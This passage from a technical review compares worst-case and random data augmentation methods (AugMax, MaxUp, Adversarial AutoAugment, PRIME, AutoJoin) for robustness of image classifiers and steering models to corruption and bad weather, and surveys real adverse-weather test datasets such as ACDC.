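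AugMax's loss also compares the prediction for an altered image with the label, which AugMix's loss never does. The published methods therefore differ in their loss as well as in how they choose $m$ and $w$. Isolating the effect of the search would require training AugMix with AugMax's loss, using a second random mixture in place of $x^*$.

### DuBIN

AugMax is usually used with DuBIN (Dual-Batch-and-Instance Normalization), a normalisation layer in the network. Wang and colleagues designed this layer because they found that AugMax's images vary so much that training becomes harder.

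Most image classifiers use batch normalisation. The network turns an image into a stack of channels, each recording how strongly a learned pattern appears at every position. Batch normalisation subtracts each channel's mean and divides by its standard deviation, both computed over all the images in the current training batch, then applies a learned scale and shift. At test time, the network instead uses running averages of the means and standard deviations from training.

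This works badly if the batch contains two very different kinds of image. Suppose a channel averages 100 on clean images and 150 on hard mixtures. The shared mean is 125, which fits neither. DuBIN therefore keeps separate batch statistics for clean and augmented images in half of the channels. For the other half, it uses instance normalisation, which computes the mean and standard deviation separately for each image.

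Instance normalisation could help in haze even without adversarial training. In the previous section's fog table, uniform haze changed the values of two surfaces from 80 and 120 to 140 and 160. Suppose these are the only two values in a channel. A batch normalisation layer with a stored mean of 100 and standard deviation of 20 maps the clear pair to −1 and 1, but the hazy pair to 2 and 3. Instance normalisation maps both pairs to −1 and 1, because it uses each image's own mean and standard deviation, which are 150 and 10 for the hazy image.

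Instance normalisation can also remove uniform haze directly after a network's first convolution. The convolution computes weighted sums of neighbouring pixels, and away from the image border, uniform haze only rescales and shifts those sums. Real fog thickens with distance, so one mean and one standard deviation per image can't undo it. Even so, if a network with DuBIN does better in fog than one without it, part of the improvement may come from the layer and not from the harder images. Both networks in a comparison should therefore have the same normalisation.

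In practice, the network has to process a test photograph with one of the two sets of statistics, and neither comes from real bad weather.

### Searching the strengths: AdvMix, AdvMax and MaxUp

Two variants of AugMax also search the operation strengths, which AugMax chooses at random. AdvMix draws the operations and mixing weights at random. It then draws five random sets of strengths, such as rotation angles and shift distances, builds an image with each set, and keeps the one with the highest loss. This is worst-of-$k$ sampling with $k=5$. AdvMax starts the same way, then runs the AugMax search for the blend and the chain weights. It also includes StAdv, an attack that distorts the image by shifting its pixels slightly, so it differs from AugMax in more than the search over strengths.

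Comparing AdvMix with AugMix nearly isolates the effect of adversarial selection, because both use the same operations and the same range of strengths. But AdvMix tries only five draws, which have a 41% chance ($1-0.9^5$) of including at least one from the hardest tenth of strength settings.

Worst-of-$k$ sampling works with any random augmentation. *MaxUp* (Gong, Ren and colleagues, 2020) made it a general training method. Selecting the worst of $k$ versions takes $k$ forward passes but no extra backward passes, so MaxUp is simpler than gradient ascent and takes less compute than training on all $k$ versions. Its ImageNet experiments used four versions made with CutMix, which pastes a patch of one photograph into another and mixes the two labels in proportion to area.

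MaxUp was designed to improve accuracy on clean photographs rather than robustness, and the improvement was small. Adding it to CutMix raised accuracy from 78.6% to 78.9% with a ResNet-50 and from 79.8% to 80.3% with a ResNet-101. To save computation, the paper used MaxUp only to fine-tune networks that had already finished ordinary training.

Gong and colleagues also derive what selecting the worst of $k$ does to the loss. Their analysis covers random pixel noise with a small standard deviation $\sigma$. To a first approximation, adding noise $z$ changes the loss by $\nabla_x\ell\cdot z$, which is a normally distributed number with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma\|\nabla_x\ell\|$. Averaged over many draws, this term vanishes. The largest of $k$ draws has a positive mean, so

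$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{i\le k}\ell(x+z_i)\Big]\approx \ell(x)+a_k\,\sigma\,\|\nabla_x\ell\|,$$

where $a_k$ is the expected maximum of $k$ standard normal draws. It is 0 for one draw, 1.03 for four and 1.54 for ten, and for large $k$ it grows only like the square root of $\ln k$. Training on the worst draw thus penalises steep slopes of the loss, whereas training on the average has no such effect at this order of approximation.

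The formula gives an estimate of how much stronger a gradient search would be. In $d$ dimensions, the noise has a typical length of $\sigma\sqrt d$, and an adversary that makes a change of this length in the direction of the gradient raises the loss by about $\sqrt d\,\sigma\|\nabla_x\ell\|$. For a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 pixel values, the factor $\sqrt d$ is about 55, compared with 1.03 for the worst of four random draws. For a fog renderer with three settings, $\sqrt d$ is about 1.7, and the worst of ten random draws already reaches 1.54. The approximation only holds for small changes, and dense fog is a large one, but it supports the earlier guess that gradient search adds much less for a weather simulator with few settings than for pixel noise.

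### A policy network rewarded for raising the loss

The choice of operation is discrete, so gradients can't adjust it directly. *Adversarial AutoAugment* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2019) uses reinforcement learning instead. It keeps most of AutoAugment's search space but rewards the controller for higher training loss rather than validation accuracy.

The controller is a small recurrent network, which makes one choice at a time and takes the earlier choices into account. It makes 20 choices to form a policy, an operation and a strength for each of the ten places in an AutoAugment policy. With 16 operations and 10 strengths there are about $10^{22}$ possible policies. At the start of each epoch (one pass through the training data), the controller generates several policies. Every batch then goes through all of them, and the model trains on all the resulting copies together. At the end of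 the epoch the controller's weights $\psi$ change according to

$$\psi\leftarrow\psi+\eta\,\frac1n\sum_{j=1}^{n}\tilde L_j\,\nabla_\psi\ln\pi_j,$$

where $n$ is the number of policies, $\pi_j$ is the probability with which the controller generated policy $j$, $\tilde L_j$ is the model's normalised average loss under that policy, and $\eta$ is a step size. This is the REINFORCE algorithm, and it needs only the value of the loss, not its slope with respect to the image operation. Suppose four policies give average losses of 0.9, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.2, and the normalisation simply subtracts the mean. The values become 0.4, 0, −0.1 and −0.3, so the update makes the controller more likely to produce the first policy again and less likely to produce the last two.

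Adversarial AutoAugment minimises an average loss over a distribution of policies, rather than training on the worst case, and that distribution shifts towards harder policies as training goes on. In Zhang and colleagues' ImageNet run, the augmentation strengths rose gradually, and the controller picked many geometric operations such as shifting, shearing and rotating. A ResNet-50 trained this way reached 79.4% accuracy on clean ImageNet photographs, compared with 76.3% for standard training.

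Blaas, Suau and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges of Adversarial Image Augmentations*, asked whether this success depended much on the images being harder. They replaced the controller with an exhaustive search of a somewhat smaller policy space. After each epoch, they measured every policy's loss on the whole CIFAR training set and chose the policy with the highest loss. On CIFAR-10, with one augmented copy per image, this search lowered test accuracy by 1.1 percentage points from a baseline of 96.8%, while choosing policies at random raised it by 0.5 points.

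The two searches also chose very different images. The exact search used rotation, colour inversion and brightness more than half the time, and picked the top two of ten strength levels 77% of the time. Zhang and colleagues' controller used all the operations about equally often and picked the top two levels less than 30% of the time, compared with 20% under uniform sampling. Blaas and colleagues conclude that the controller sampled fairly uniformly and that its success came from this randomness, perhaps helped by the gradual increase in difficulty.

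That is a plausible reading, but the exact search used by Blaas and colleagues is a harsh version of worst-case training. It applies a single worst policy to every image until the next search, which removes nearly all diversity. AugMax and MaxUp choose separately for each image from fresh random draws, so the result may not apply to them. Blaas and colleagues also tried schedules that combined hard and easy augmentations. On CIFAR-10, with two copies per image, pairing the hardest policy with an easy one gained 0.8 points over the baseline, the same as random selection. A schedule that introduced hard policies midway and returned to easy ones at the end gained 0.9 points there, but did worse than random selection on CIFAR-100. All these tests used clean photographs, where strong distortions help least.

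### Searching the weights of an image-to-image network

The methods so far depend on a hand-written list of operations. *Defending Against Image Corruptions Through Adversarial Augmentations* (Calian, Stimberg and colleagues, 2021) describes AdversarialAugment, which needs no such list. It starts from a pre-trained network that outputs nearly the same image it receives, such as one trained to compress images or increase their resolution. Small changes to the network's weights distort its output, and the method searches for the changes that raise the classifier's loss most.

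Let $\phi_i$ be the weights in layer $i$ of this network and $\delta_i$ the change to them. The permitted set contains all changes with

$$\frac{\|\delta_i\|_2}{\|\phi_i\|_2}\le\nu\quad\text{in every layer.}$$

The search starts from random changes within this limit. At each step it passes the image through the altered network and the classifier, computes the slope of the loss with respect to the $\delta_i$, and moves them by the sign of that slope. If a layer's change exceeds the limit, the method shrinks it back to the limit. On CIFAR-10, Calian and colleagues use $\nu=0.015$, so if a layer's weights have a length of 20, the change can have a length of at most 0.3. If a step takes it to 0.5, the method multiplies the change by 0.6. The classifier then trains on the final distorted image with its original label.

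This search has far more freedom than AugMax because the super-resolution network has about 1.4 million weights, while AugMax has only three free numbers. Gradient ascent can therefore improve on random draws much more than it can in AugMax, as with pixel noise. Each step requires gradients through both the image-altering network and the classifier, computed separately for each image.

DeepAugment is a randomized counterpart that distorts the weights and internal values of two of the same networks with hand-designed random operations, such as zeroing or negating weights. The two methods use different sets of distortions, however, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of the search. Calian and colleagues prove that, given enough data, idealised versions of both would learn to classify corrupted images correctly if their distortions cover every corruption in the test and never change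 the correct label. Because this guarantee is the same for random sampling and worst-case search, any practical advantage of one over the other has to come from learning faster, using a limited model better, or covering more corruptions.

It seems doubtful that the method can reproduce weather well. Calian and colleagues tested whether weight changes could turn clean CIFAR-10 images into their corrupted versions. Two of their networks reproduced most of the 15 corruptions well, but not snow or brightness. The test lightly penalised large weight changes but did not impose the limit $\nu$ used in training, so the range of images produced in training may be even narrower.

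(Calian and colleagues use the name AdvMix for an older method, Adversarial Mixing, which searches the internal settings of a generative model. It has nothing to do with the AugMax variant.)

### Keeping the label correct

Every worst-case method needs a way to avoid destroying the image, because an image that no longer shows its labelled object has a very high loss. The methods differ in how they do this.

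| Method | What it searches | Gradients through the image operation? | What protects the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| AugMax | Blend and chain weights | No, only through the averaging | Preset strength ranges, early stopping |
| AdvMix | Operation strengths, worst of five sets | No | Preset strength ranges, random blending with the original |
| AdvMax | Strengths, then blend and chain weights, plus a pixel warp | Only for the warp | Preset strength ranges, limits on the warp |
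| MaxUp | Which of $k$ random versions to use | No | The limits of the random augmentation; CutMix also mixes the labels |
| Adversarial AutoAugment | Probabilities of operations and strengths | No | A moderate range of strengths |
| AdversarialAugment | Weights of an image-to-image network | Yes | The limit $\nu$ and a similarity check |

The similarity check in AdversarialAugment is the only protection here that is applied to the finished image. It uses the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares local brightness, contrast and structure and equals 1 for identical pictures. If the distorted image scores too low, the method searches blends of it and the original for one that is similar enough. A realistic foggy image might fail this check because of its low contrast, even if a person can still recognize everything in it.

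Fixed limits on augmentation still allow some images whose labels are wrong, and a search for high loss tends to select them. Suppose CutMix pastes a patch over 30% of a photograph of a dog and hides the whole dog. The mixed label still gives "dog" a share of 70%. Random augmentation occasionally produces such an image, but MaxUp will usually select it over three versions in which the dog is visible. Label errors that are rare in the random draws therefore become more common among the images the model trains on.

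Segmentation makes this problem worse. If AdvMix searched over rotation angles while the label map stayed in place, it would often choose the largest rotation because that mislabels the most pixels. Leaving out geometric operations therefore matters even more for AdvMix than for a segmentation version of AugMix.

Rendered fog keeps the labels aligned, but it can hide the objects. At a density of 0.02 per metre, two surfaces 200 metres away differ by one brightness level out of 255, yet the label map may still mark one as a car and the other as road. A search over density will favour such images, and training on them teaches the model to guess. Either the upper limit on density has to prevent this, or the loss could leave out pixels whose transmission falls below some threshold. Randomly sampled fog has the same problem, but only in the draws that are this dense.

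## What do the gains on simulated corruptions consist of?

Wang and colleagues published AugMax in 2021 and compared it with AugMix on four simulated corruption benchmarks: ImageNet-C, its CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 equivalents, and a corrupted form of Tiny ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet. The table gives corruption accuracy in percent. ResNet18, WRN40-2 and ResNeXt29 are image classifiers, and "ordinary" training uses only light augmentation such as flips and small shifts.

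| Test set | Network | Ordinary | AugMix | AugMax with DuBIN | Gain over AugMix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | ResNet18 | 74.75 | 89.49 | 90.36 | 0.87 |
| CIFAR-10-C | WRN40-2 | 73.71 | 89.01 | 90.67 | 1.66 |
| CIFAR-10-C | ResNeXt29 | 71.70 | 89.08 | 92.11 | 3.03 |
| CIFAR-100-C | ResNet18 | 48.46 | 62.67 | 65.75 | 3.08 |
| CIFAR-100-C | WRN40-2 | 46.80 | 64.56 | 66.35 | 1.79 |
| CIFAR-100-C | ResNeXt29 | 47.76 | 65.37 | 68.86 | 3.49 |
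| Tiny ImageNet-C | ResNet18 | 23.91 | 36.85 | 38.67 | 1.82 |
| ImageNet-C | ResNet18 | 30.91 | 34.58 | 35.01 | 0.43 |

AugMax scores highest in every row, but AugMix alone provides between 82% and 94% of AugMax's improvement over ordinary training. AugMax beats AugMix by more than three points only on the small CIFAR images. On ImageNet-C it gains 0.43 points, while accuracy on clean ImageNet images falls by about the same amount, from 68.06% to 67.62%. Wang and colleagues report one ImageNet figure per method and no spread over repeated runs, so a second pair of runs might well reverse the order of the two methods.

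On ImageNet-C, adding random variety helped much more than switching to worst-case augmentation. When Wang and colleagues added DeepAugment's randomly distorted images to AugMix, corruption accuracy rose from 34.58% to 45.84%. Replacing AugMix with its worst-case version, AugMax, in that combination added another 0.71 points.

None of these tests uses real bad weather. The closest to a real-world test is CIFAR-10.1, a second set of ordinary photographs that other researchers collected to repeat the CIFAR-10 test. AugMax scored 90.64% on it, while AugMix and ordinary training both scored 88.90%. So AugMax's benefit isn't limited to software corruptions, but CIFAR-10.1 doesn't test performance in fog.

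### The share that comes with normalisation

AugMax's network in these comparisons also uses DuBIN, which combines separate batch statistics with instance normalisation. Wang and colleagues separated the effect of DuBIN from that of the search for WRN40-2 on the two CIFAR benchmarks. They trained each combination three times with different random seeds and reported the mean and standard deviation.

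| Training images | Normalisation | CIFAR-10-C | CIFAR-100-C |
|---|---|---|---|
| AugMix | Ordinary batch | 89.01 ± 0.03 | 64.56 ± 0.04 |
| AugMix | Batch and instance | 89.17 ± 0.24 | 63.94 ± 0.28 |
| AugMix | Separate batch statistics | 89.11 ± 0.21 | 64.07 ± 0.38 |
| AugMix | DuBIN (both changes) | 89.74 ± 0.35 | 65.02 ± 0.58 |
| AugMax | Separate batch statistics | 89.60 ± 0.62 | 65.06 ± 0.28 |
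| AugMax | DuBIN (both changes) | 90.67 ± 0.16 | 66.35 ± 0.21 |

On CIFAR-10-C, AugMax with the DuBIN layer scores 1.66 points higher than AugMix. Adding the layer to AugMix accounts for 0.73 of those points, or 44%, and switching from AugMix to AugMax accounts for the other 0.93. On CIFAR-100-C, the layer accounts for 0.46 of 1.79 points, or 26%.

These shares depend on the order in which the two changes are made. If both networks have separate batch statistics but no instance normalisation, AugMax beats AugMix by only 0.49 points on CIFAR-10-C and 0.99 on CIFAR-100-C. Adding instance normalisation then improves AugMax by 1.07 and 1.29 points. The worst-case search seems to work better with instance normalisation, which fits Wang and colleagues' reason for designing DuBIN.

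Three runs give only a rough estimate of the noise. From the reported spreads, the standard error is about 0.2 for the 0.93-point difference and 0.4 for the corresponding 1.33-point difference on CIFAR-100-C, so AugMax probably has an advantage even when the normalisation is the same. The evidence is weaker for the 0.46-point gain from normalisation on CIFAR-100-C, which has a standard error of about 0.3, and for the 0.49-point advantage without instance normalisation, which has a standard error of about 0.4.

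Even the 0.93 points may not all come from the search, because AugMix and AugMax also use different losses, and the ablation has no run of AugMix with AugMax's loss.

The weight $\lambda$ on the consistency term matters at least as much as the search. On CIFAR-10-C, AugMax with DuBIN scores 90.67% with $\lambda=10$ but 88.89% with $\lambda=1$, slightly below AugMix with ordinary normalisation. For ResNet18 on CIFAR-100, Wang and colleagues found that $\lambda=1$ worked better, and they used it for the 65.75% in the first table. In another comparison with the same network and test set, AugMax scored 64.02%, presumably with the usual $\lambda=10$. If so, tuning $\lambda$ accounts for 1.73 of the 3.08 points by which AugMax beat AugMix. Wang and colleagues mention no similar tuning for AugMix.

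Searching longer made little difference. Doubling the maximum number of steps from five to ten raised the CIFAR-10-C score from 90.49% to 90.67%, a gain about as large as the variation between seeds. When Wang and colleagues let the search continue past the first misclassified mixture to a second or third, the score fell to 90.38% and then 90.21%. These drops are small, but they provide no evidence that harder mixtures would help.

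There is no such ablation for ImageNet. The 35.01% is for AugMax with DuBIN, and the 34.58% is for plain AugMix. On the CIFAR benchmarks, DuBIN alone raised the score by more than this 0.43-point difference, so the search may have contributed nothing on ImageNet-C, or even lowered the score slightly.

### Hard images without the variety

Wang and colleagues also used ResNet18 on CIFAR-100 to test AdvMix and AdvMax, the two variants that search the operation strengths. For comparison, they trained on adversarial pixel noise, both alone and with AugMix. The last column is the difference between clean and corruption accuracy.

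| Training | Clean CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-100-C | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 77.99 | 48.46 | 29.5 |
| AugMix | 78.23 | 62.67 | 15.6 |
| Adversarial pixel noise | 60.94 | 47.71 | 13.2 |
| AugMix and adversarial pixel noise | 61.68 | 51.39 | 10.3 |
| AdvMix | 72.36 | 56.89 | 15.5 |
| AdvMax | 56.61 | 38.65 | 18.0 |
| AugMax with DuBIN | 78.52 | 64.02 | 14.5 |

AdvMax scores almost ten points lower on corrupted images than ordinary training. AdvMix scores higher than ordinary training but 5.8 points below AugMix, although its search is only five random tries. Wang and colleagues conclude that hardness helps only when combined with diversity, and their results support that for this set of operations.

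AdvMix trails AugMix by nearly as much on clean images as on corrupted ones, so the two models lose almost the same amount of accuracy when images are corrupted. Choosing the worst strengths seems to have made the model a poorer classifier in general, without making it more sensitive to corruption. Ruined training images would have this effect. On a picture 32 pixels wide, a large shift can push much of the object out of the frame, and picking the highest loss out of five will favour such shifts.

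Engstrom and colleagues had more success training on the worst of ten rotations and shifts, which worked better than training on random ones even when the test images were randomly transformed. But they trained and tested on the same kinds of transformation. CIFAR-100-C contains blur, noise and simulated weather, and training on worst-case rotations may not help with those.

The StAdv warp may also have contributed to one of the two failures. Wang and colleagues mention the warp right after describing AdvMax, but in a sentence that names AdvMix, so it could have lowered either score. Neither failure rules out a search over fog density, since fog leaves every object in place.

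### More variety without a search

Since AugMax, several random methods have improved on AugMix by changing the images it generates. *PRIME* (Modas, Rade and colleagues, 2021) keeps AugMix's basic structure but replaces its operations with three broad families of random changes, which filter the image, warp it smoothly or remap its colours. PRIME chooses the strength of each change at random, without using the model.

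With ResNet-18, PRIME improved on AugMix's corruption accuracy, from 88.6% to 89.8% on CIFAR-10-C and from 64.9% to 68.2% on CIFAR-100-C. These gains of 1.2 and 3.3 points are slightly larger than AugMax's gains of 0.87 and 3.08 with the same network. The final scores are harder to compare because AugMix scored 64.9% on CIFAR-100-C in the PRIME study and 62.67% in Wang and colleagues'. That 2.23-point difference for the same method is larger than half of the gains in AugMax's table.

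PRIME's advantage grows on larger photographs. On ImageNet-C, with a ResNet-50, it scored 55.0% without the consistency loss that AugMix used, compared with 48.3% for AugMix and 52.6% for DeepAugment. AugMax's gain was much smaller, at 0.43 points, but it came from a smaller network, so the two results aren't directly comparable.

One experiment in *PRIME* bears directly on hardness. It used altered images that were made before training and left unchanged, so they couldn't be adapted to the model's errors. On ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, the model reached about 65% on the corrupted test set with one fixed altered copy of each photograph and 67.2% with four. Drawing new images throughout training gave 68.8%. AugMix, which also draws new images throughout, reached 60.7% even with its consistency loss. In this experiment, a better range of images helped more than continually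 drawing new ones from a narrower range, without any selection of hard cases.

To explain PRIME's success, Modas and colleagues made 100 altered versions of each of 1,000 ImageNet photographs and, for every ImageNet-C corruption of the same photograph, found the most similar version. They measured similarity by the cosine distance between the two images' features in a separately trained network. The average distance was 0.0077 for PRIME, 0.0175 for AugMix and 0.0254 for the unaltered photographs. Without the mixing step, PRIME's distance rose to 0.0106 and AugMix's to 0.0206. Part of the gain on a corruption benchmark may therefore come from training images that happen to look like the test images, even when the designer left the test corruptions out of training.

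Most of the gain on simulated weather comes from random filters. ImageNet-C's weather group consists of snow, frost, fog and a brightness change. On the ImageNet-100 version, training with random filters alone raised accuracy on this group from 54.8% to 66.6%. Smooth warps alone gave 57.6%, colour changes alone 54.4%, and all three together 66.0%. Filters can help with fog because their weights rarely add up to one, so on an evenly coloured patch a filter multiplies the brightness. Modas and colleagues observed that mixing filtered images with the original produces changes of brightness and contrast much like those in ImageNet-C, and uniform haze is a change of this kind.

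Scaling up the strengths of all PRIME's alterations by a common factor raised accuracy on corrupted images only up to a point. Beyond that, accuracy fell slightly on both clean and corrupted images.

PRIME's main results don't include AugMax, although Modas and colleagues cite it as an adversarial counterpart of AugMix. They object that such methods are too complex for large-scale tasks. That objection seems too harsh for AugMax, since Wang and colleagues found that training with it on ImageNet takes about twice as long as ordinary training.

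Later work has mostly compared random methods with one another. *PixMix* (2021) mixes fractals and other intricate pictures into the training photographs. *A Flat Minima Perspective on Understanding Augmentations and Model Robustness* (2025) reran PixMix alongside AugMix, RandAugment and DeepAugment, and found that it improved robustness on ImageNet but lowered clean accuracy by 2.6 points, compared with 0.15 points for AugMix. According to *Stylized Synthetic Augmentation further improves Corruption Robustness* (2025), NoisyMix is the top method for corrupted CIFAR images on the public leaderboard RobustBench. NoisyMix combines AugMix and its consistency loss with added noise and mixes the network's internal features. An overview in *Suppress and Diversify* (2026) describes AugMix's successors as methods that mix in changes of style, shape and frequency content.

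Even random noise can improve AugMix as much as the adversarial search did. *Interleaved Noise Injection Improves Clean, Corrupted, and OOD Performance* (2026) added random impulse noise to AugMix and lowered the average error over ImageNet-C's 15 corruptions from 83.2% to 82.1%. The test itself includes noise, but the error also fell on all four weather corruptions. The models were weak, misclassifying more than four in five corrupted images, so the result may not hold for better ones.

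This literature seems to lack a comparison of AugMax with PRIME or PixMix that uses the same network and training recipe. Until someone runs one, there is no good evidence that adversarial mixing would add anything to the better random methods.

### Steering a car through simulated weather

Two studies make the comparison on a driving task, in which models predict the steering angle from a single front-camera image. The score is the share of predictions within a set limit of the correct angle, averaged over six limits: 1.5, 3, 7.5, 15, 30 and 75 degrees. (Both studies call this mean accuracy, but it is unrelated to mAcc in segmentation.) A prediction that is 5 degrees off meets four of the six limits and scores 67%, so a model can score well despite errors that would matter on the road.

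*Gradient-Free Adversarial Training Against Image Corruption for Learning-based Steering* (Shen, Zheng and colleagues, 2021) uses nine simple alterations: blur, noise, lens distortion, and changes to red, green, blue, hue, saturation and brightness.

1. Make several altered copies of the whole dataset for each alteration, each copy at a fixed strength. To space the strengths sensibly, the method uses the Fréchet Inception Distance, which measures how far the features of one image collection lie from those of another.
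2. Test the current model on all the copies. For each of the nine alterations, keep the copy on which the model scores lowest.
3. Combine these nine copies with the clean images and train on them for some epochs. Then return to step 2.
4. At the end, fine-tune on clean images alone, and stop if accuracy on the clean and altered images together starts to fall.

This is worst-case augmentation without gradients, because the search only has to compare scores. It also guarantees some diversity, since every round includes all nine kinds of alteration and only their strengths change.

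The study includes a control model that trains on all the altered copies without selecting any. On SullyChen, a set of driving images, this plain augmentation improved the average score on unfamiliar corruptions by 7.92 points over the baseline. The selective method gained 9.06 points, and 13.81 after Shen and colleagues added a branch to the network that processes the image's frequency content. The branch therefore accounts for 4.75 of the 5.89 points by which the full method beats plain augmentation, and selection and the final fine-tuning together account for the other 1.14. Selection looks better on images with several alterations at once, where plain augmentation gained 11.97 points, the selective method 17.74 and the full method 22.12, but those test images combine the same nine alterations used in training.

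Shen and colleagues also report an error of 15.4% on CIFAR-100-C for a ResNeXt with their method, against 34.9% with AugMix. This result is hard to take at face value, because it would make their network more accurate on corrupted images than Wang and colleagues' ResNeXt29 was on clean ones, where its error was 19.3%, and nothing in the method explains such a large improvement.

*AutoJoin* (Villarreal, Poudel and colleagues, 2022) uses the same nine alterations but draws their strengths at random. Training starts with clean images, and the upper limit on strength rises by a tenth of its final value after each epoch in which the loss improves. Each image gets one alteration at a random strength below the current limit. A decoder also tries to reconstruct the clean image from the altered one, so the network learns denoising and steering together. The decoder is removed for testing. AutoJoin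 is randomized augmentation with a rising scale and an extra training task. Villarreal and colleagues call it adversarial training, although it never searches for the alteration with the highest loss.

The table gives their scores on the "Unseen" test images for SullyChen and for A2D2, a driving dataset from Audi. All the models are built on the same small steering network.

| Method | Selects hard images? | SullyChen | A2D2 |
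|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images only | No | 67.38 | 59.41 |
| AugMix | No | 74.73 | 71.54 |
| AugMax | Yes | 76.45 | 72.74 |
| MaxUp | Yes | 73.46 | 76.78 |
| Shen and colleagues | Yes | 78.49 | 75.30 |
| AutoJoin | No | 81.86 | 80.31 |

The "unseen" category covers seven kinds of corruption at five strengths each, and fewer than half of the kinds are weather. The appendix to *AutoJoin* lists fog, snow, rain, frost, two kinds of blur and compression, and attributes them all to ImageNet-C. But ImageNet-C has no rain, and Shen and colleagues, whose recipe the test follows, list pixelation instead, so "rain" is probably a mistake. The remaining weather corruptions are fog, snow and frost, which are software overlays on the driving photographs. None of the seven simulates night. Because the scores average over all 35 cases, a method could rank first because it handles blur and compression well.

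AugMax beat AugMix by 1.72 points on SullyChen and 1.20 on A2D2. But its average error on A2D2 was larger, at 11.87 degrees versus 11.44, so the ranking there depends on the score used. The AugMax tested here also can't be exactly the original method, because the original's stopping rule requires a predicted class and a steering model predicts an angle.

MaxUp's results are even less consistent. It scores below AugMix on SullyChen but beats both AugMax and Shen and colleagues' method on A2D2. Shen and colleagues suggest that MaxUp loses diversity by keeping only the worst version of each image, which would explain its result on SullyChen but not the one on A2D2.

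AutoJoin's denoising task may have contributed to its lead, so the lead alone doesn't show that random strengths are better than selected ones. Without denoising, AutoJoin's score on SullyChen fell from 81.86 to 81.09, still 2.6 points above Shen and colleagues' method, so denoising explains less than a quarter of the lead there. When Villarreal and colleagues kept the denoising but drew from Shen and colleagues' five fixed strengths instead of a continuous range, the score fell to 80.92 on SullyChen and by 1.9 points on A2D2. Drawing random strengths from a continuous range therefore seems useful in itself. But on Waymo, a larger driving dataset, the complete AutoJoin beat Shen and colleagues' method by only 0.24 points.

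The list of alterations had a larger effect. When Villarreal and colleagues removed the hue, saturation and brightness changes from AutoJoin, its "Unseen" score fell by 1.1 to 3.7 points on all four datasets they used. On SullyChen and A2D2, this drop exceeds AugMax's advantage over AugMix. The published versions of AugMix and AugMax include no brightness or colour changes, so if Villarreal and colleagues kept those lists, both methods started at a disadvantage in simulated fog and snow.

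## Which real photographs serve as the test, and can simulated weather stand in for them?

The usual test for segmentation in real bad weather is ACDC, the Adverse Conditions Dataset with Correspondences, on which the HRNet scores at the start were measured. Sakaridis and colleagues recorded it over several days of driving in Switzerland, mostly in towns but also on highways and in the countryside. They selected 4,006 photographs, with 1,000 each of fog, rain and snow and 1,006 of night. Professional annotators labelled them with the same 19 classes as Cityscapes, so a model trained on Cityscapes can run on ACDC unchanged.

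Each ACDC recording contains only one adverse condition. The foggy videos, for example, come from daytime drives without rain or snow. The team also kept only the stretches with intense weather. ACDC therefore can't be used to test a model in light drizzle or in rain after dark.

The dataset has 1,600 training, 406 validation and 2,000 test photographs, and no place appears in more than one of these sets. The test labels are secret, so researchers submit their predictions to a server for scoring.

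For every drive in bad weather, the team drove the same route again on a clear day and used GPS readings to pair the frames. Annotators first labelled what they could recognize in the bad-weather photograph alone. They then looked at the clear photograph and the surrounding video to label much of what they had left blank, such as road hidden under snow. A model is therefore scored on some pixels that a person couldn't identify from the bad-weather photograph alone, and even an excellent model would fall short of 100.

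The 2021 release of ACDC had no labels for the clear photographs. A later version labelled 1,503 clear photographs, bringing the labelled total to 5,509. The pairs are only roughly aligned, and *WeatherProof* (2023) criticises ACDC for lacking accurate pairs of clean and bad-weather images. Cars and pedestrians have also moved between the two drives. The pairs are good enough for comparing average scores over the same places, but not for comparing photographs pixel by pixel.

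### Other collections

| Test set | Labelled bad-weather images | Conditions | Where recorded |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | 4,006 | Fog, night, rain, snow (about 1,000 each) | Switzerland |
| Foggy Zurich | 40 | Fog | Zurich |
| Foggy Driving | 101 | Fog | Zurich, plus pictures from the web |
| Dark Zurich | 201 | Night | Zurich |
| BDD100K | 1,346 | 23 fog, 345 night, 213 rain, 765 snow | United States |
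| IDD-AW | 5,000 | Rain, fog, low light, snow | India |

The older fog and night sets also use the Cityscapes classes, but they are so small that a single object can affect the result. A set of 40 photographs may contain only one or two buses, yet "bus" can count for one nineteenth of the mIoU. If a new method raises the IoU for that class from 20 to 80 by segmenting one bus correctly, mIoU rises by 3.2 points.

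BDD100K has 10,000 photographs with segmentation labels, but few show bad weather. Sakaridis and colleagues went through the photographs by hand to get the counts in the table. They also warn that the labels contain severe errors because annotators used the same procedure for bad weather as for good. They were promoting a rival dataset, but their criticism is plausible, since an annotator who sees only a dark photograph has to guess at parts of it.

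*Contrastive Model Adaptation for Cross Condition Robustness in Semantic Segmentation* (Bruggemann, 2023) describes ACG, a benchmark that combines photographs from BDD100K, Foggy Zurich, Foggy Driving and WildDash2 (a varied collection of difficult road scenes). According to *BTSeg* (2023), ACG has 121 images of fog, 225 of rain, 276 of snow and 300 of night. Some images show combinations of conditions that ACDC leaves out, such as rain at night. A model trained on any of the four source datasets can't be tested fairly on ACG.

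IDD-AW comes from IIIT, an Indian research institute, and shows crowded roads with little lane discipline. More than 300 of its images contain over 20 vehicles, people or animals, compared with about ten images in ACDC. Its most detailed label set has 30 classes, including autorickshaws and animals, so anyone testing a Cityscapes model has to decide how the two sets of classes correspond. If a Cityscapes model does badly on IDD-AW, the traffic may be as much the cause as the fog. The ordinary India Driving Dataset could help separate the two effects. Its images come from Hyderabad, Bangalore and their outskirts, so *Reliability in Semantic Segmentation* (2023) uses it as an example of a change in location.

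*OOD-CV* (Zhao, Yu and colleagues, 2021) is a classification test that includes real bad weather, which the usual tests of AugMix and AugMax lack. It has ten object categories and examines changes in weather, pose, shape, texture and background separately. Methods for improving robustness had only marginal effects on this test and sometimes made models less robust, and the extended version, *OOD-CV-v2* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2023), reports the same. That finding combines all the kinds of change, so it gives reason for caution about simulated benchmarks but is not specific to weather.

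### Weather, place and camera

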